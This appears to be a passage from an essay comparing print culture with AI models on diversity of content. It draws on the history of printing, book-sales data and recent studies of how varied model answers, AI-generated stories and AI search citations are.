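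Eisenstein accepts that printers duplicated old texts faster than new ones during the first centuries of printing, but she suggests that the old texts helped to produce the new theories of the period. Scholars who owned one text tended to spend their time commenting on it, while those who owned many could compare authors and notice disagreements. Two books make one pair to compare, and 20 make 190. Eisenstein calls her ideas speculative and offers them as hypotheses for other historians to test.

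If she is right, a medium can return to old material and still help people think of new ideas. This depends on readers seeing the texts side by side, with their disagreements intact. A model that has learned from the same 20 books might combine them in new ways too, but a reader who gets one blended answer can't compare the books.

Print also reduced variety in written language. Febvre and Martin argue that it did more than anything else to shape Europe's national languages. Spelling became fixed, and people wrote less and less in languages such as Provençal and Irish. Luther's Bible sold so widely that few printers dared to change his vocabulary.

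### What readers buy and remember

Old books still sell very well. In the first half of 2025, according to Publishers Weekly (2025), Americans bought about 436,000 copies of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*, from 1990, and 250,000 of Eric Carle's *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, from 1969. In children's fiction, only a new Dog Man book outsold the Dr. Seuss title. Publishers Weekly also reports that Bible sales reached 19 million in 2025, a 21-year high. That is about 2.5% of the 762.4 million printed books it counts as sold in the US that year.

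The book trade calls titles from earlier years the backlist. Hollywood Entertainment News' *The Best-Selling Backlist Books of 2025* says the backlist accounts for the vast majority of book purchases, though it gives no exact share. Its list of the year's top backlist titles starts with *Fahrenheit 451*, *Animal Farm* and *1984*. A backlist book need not be very old, however. Only one of the ten best-selling nonfiction books in the US in 2025 came out that year, but the top seller, Mel Robbins's *The Let Them Theory*, was from 2024.

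These figures also do not show that readers prefer old books to new ones, because far more titles exist from all earlier years combined than from any single year. If new books made up 2% of the titles on sale and 20% of purchases, their share of purchases would be ten times their share of titles. Readers would be favoring new books even though 80% of purchases were of older ones.

Over time, readers forget nearly everything that is published. The literary historian Franco Moretti's essay "The Slaughterhouse of Literature", included in *Distant Reading*, is about this. Elsewhere, Moretti notes that a canon of 200 novels would sound very large for nineteenth-century Britain but still be under 1% of the novels published there. Nobody knows the exact total, which may be 20,000, 30,000 or more. A canon is the set of books that scholars study, so some of the other novels may still have readers.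 Still, the comparison shows that a print culture can preserve many books while its readers pay attention to very few of them.

### Comparing readers with a model

Collision probability, the chance that two randomly drawn choices are the same, allows a direct comparison of the two. The figures in this table are invented.

| Case | Shares | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who spread evenly over ten books | 10% each | 0.10 |
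| A model that gives three answers | 70%, 20% and 10% | 0.54 |
| Readers who crowd onto one of ten books | 73% for one, 3% for each of the others | 0.54 |

Readers are much more varied than the model in the first case but no more varied in the last, even though the library there holds ten books and the model gives only three answers. So we can't tell from the number of books whether readers will be more varied than the model.

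The comparison has to concern one specific need, because nobody chooses among all printed books at once. *The Let Them Theory* sold more than 2.7 million copies in the US in 2025, about 0.35% of all printed books sold, so the chance that two random purchases were both that book is only about 1 in 80,000. But those sales include cookbooks, Bibles and picture books. Among people looking for a self-help book, the chance would be far higher.

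A fair test would compare records of what people borrowed or bought for a particular purpose, such as learning to keep bees, with a model's answers to the same number of similar requests from the same period. The records would have to include every title, since a bestseller list leaves out titles that few people choose. Researchers would also need to count different editions of a work as one title.

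Small samples need care as well. If ten readers each pick a different book, squaring the shares gives 0.10, although no two readers made the same choice. It is better to count the matching pairs:

C = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [N(N − 1)]

Here n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of people who chose each book, and N is the total number of people. For the ten readers, this gives zero.

Even with good records, books are hard to compare with AI answers. People who borrow the same book may read different chapters, and different books on beekeeping may give the same advice. Researchers have therefore compared smaller units, such as factual claims and plot events.

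### Claims in model answers and on web pages

In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), Wright, Masud and colleagues compared the range of claims in AI models' answers with the range on web pages. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall, using 200 differently worded prompts for each topic. Software split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. The researchers took up to 40 web pages for each topic from a Google search.

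Their measure of variety is e^H, where H is the entropy of the claims. It gives the number of equally common claims that would have the same entropy. The ten evenly read books in the table would score 10, and the model with three answers would score about 2.2.

Web search had an average variety score of 3,110, about 19% higher than the 2,621 scored by GPT-5, the most varied model. The true gap is probably larger, because the search sample often covered less of its source's range than the other samples did, even after the researchers estimated each sample's coverage and trimmed the more complete ones to match.

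The gap narrowed over time. In every model family except Qwen, newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Giving models passages from search results also raised the average score by about 657 from a base of 940. This helped most with topics from countries for which the search results were varied, such as the US.

Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, which Wright and colleagues attribute to larger models memorizing more. Another possible reason is that smaller models make more factual errors. The study did not check whether claims were true, so each different error counted as additional variety.

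The comparison is also between what is available in each medium, not what one person sees. Hardly anyone reads 40 pages on a topic or asks a model the same thing in 200 ways. Someone who reads only the top result may well see fewer different claims than someone who asks a chatbot for an essay.

The answers also reflected English sources more than local ones. The researchers matched the models' claims about eight countries to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The English articles were significantly better represented for five of the countries, and the local-language articles for none. All the prompts were in English, so this does not show how the models would answer in the local languages.

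### Plots and stories

In a short story by Franz Kafka, a man asks a policeman for directions, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. For *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 continue the story 100 times from just before that reply. None of the continuations resembled Kafka's ending. In 50 of them, the policeman told the man to take the second left, and in 16 he mentioned a bakery.

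To measure this kind of repetition, the researchers cut 100 human stories and plot summaries, and model-written versions based on the same prompts, into short segments. They had a model write 20 new continuations from each earlier point in a story and counted how many contained a similar event. The uniqueness score for segment i is

score = −(λ log pᵢ₁ + λ² log pᵢ₂ + …) / (λ + λ² + …)

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of continuations from point j that contain the event. The weight λ is 0.9, so an event counts as less unique if the model produces it after seeing only the start of the story.

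Human stories scored much higher than those of GPT-4 and Llama 3, with a gap of more than 6 points over Llama's. When GPT-4 wrote the continuations for Llama's stories instead, the scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, so the two models shared many plot ideas.

The exact size of the gap means little, because a single match can change a score by more than 10 points. An event that appears in one continuation out of 20 scores 3.0, but one that never appears seems to score 13.8, apparently because the calculation replaces zero with one in a million.

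More importantly, the method compares human stories only with model continuations. It shows that models repeat their own plots and rarely come up with those of people, but not how often people repeat each other's plots. Thennal D K and Hatzel partly fill this gap with their finding that stories by leading models were more alike than human stories were.

When people write with a model's help, their stories can become more alike too. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. One group worked alone, another could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

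Access to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9.0%. The writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity gained the most. But the stories also became more similar to the average story in their group, by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 points with up to five, on a scale from 0 to 100. These increases are small on that scale, but they equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range of scores among people who wrote alone.

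Each writer therefore had a reason to use the model even though the collection became less varied. Essays show a similar pattern. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's essays did.

No group in Doshi and Hauser's experiment got its ideas from a book, and writers who all used the same anthology might also have written more similar stories. How the ideas are produced matters too. In a follow-up, *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), the researchers had a model write the ideas as ten different personas, and the resulting stories were about as varied as those of people working alone. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested only a few combinations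 of models, tasks and users, so it is too early to say how much variety writers usually lose.

### Which websites AI search cites

AI search tends to cite less popular websites than ordinary search does, which suggests that AI systems don't always favor popular sources. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) sent 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and five AI search systems. Of the sites in Google's ordinary results, 89% were among the million most visited, compared with 81–86% for the AI systems. More than a quarter of the sites cited in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its results, were not in the top 100 ordinary results.

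GPT-4o was a partial exception when search was optional. It cited fewer sites from the top million than any other system, but the ones it did cite were typically more popular, with a median rank of 1,124, compared with 2,352 for ordinary search. It seldom searched, averaging less than one link per query.

The difference is larger for the source that users see first. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, tested 11,500 queries and found that this source came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites 52.7% of the time in ordinary Google search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini.

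Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC and Reuters, all of which block the crawler that Google uses for its AI products. Blocking explains only part of the difference, because both AI systems still cited popular sites less often when the researchers accounted for it. A publisher can use blocking to remove its work from an AI system's sources, but it can't remove books that libraries already own.

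Attention still concentrates on a few sites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that AI search systems cite a small group of sites repeatedly and a very large number hardly ever. Wikipedia alone received 15.2% of the citations to the top 25 sites.

Citing more obscure websites did not make the AI answers broader. Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to identify the main ideas relevant to each query. Ordinary search results covered 78% of them on average, and the AI systems covered 71–78%. For ambiguous queries, ordinary search covered a median of 67%, compared with 55% for AI Overviews.

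Ordinary search results also show more disagreement than an AI system's single reply. Kirsten and colleagues asked questions that called for a yes, a no or a mixed answer, and all of the top ten results fell into the same category in only 16% of cases. Asking the AI system again changed its reply's category in 9–28% of cases, but a user who asks only once would not notice. Eisenstein thought readers could find this kind of disagreement by keeping several books on one shelf.

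### Asking for something obscure

A defender of models could reply that people can ask for less familiar material. When Lichtenberg and colleagues asked for niche films, GPT-4's recommendations became less popular than the films people usually watched. A model can also help someone who remembers a novel's plot but not its title, which a catalog arranged by author and title cannot do. In such cases, a model can make a rare book easier to find than it was with a print catalog.

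But users have to know there is something else to ask for. According to *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), models repeatedly asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know many others. A student who has heard of Euler's proof can request it by name, and one who hasn't might still ask for five different proofs, but only after realizing that a theorem can have more than one.

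Library users face a similar problem, since they need a subject or an author to search a catalog. But open shelves group books by subject, so someone looking for a well-known book may notice an obscure one beside it. A model can give users a similar chance to discover obscure work if it lists alternatives they didn't ask for.

Users also need a way to check the result. A reader cannot tell from a title alone whether a book exists, whereas a mathematician can verify an unfamiliar proof by reading it. Models invent more references when a topic is rare, so the risk is greatest for the books that are hardest to find in other ways. Looking up a suggested title in a library catalog takes a minute and will usually expose an invented one, but it will not reveal the books that the model left out.
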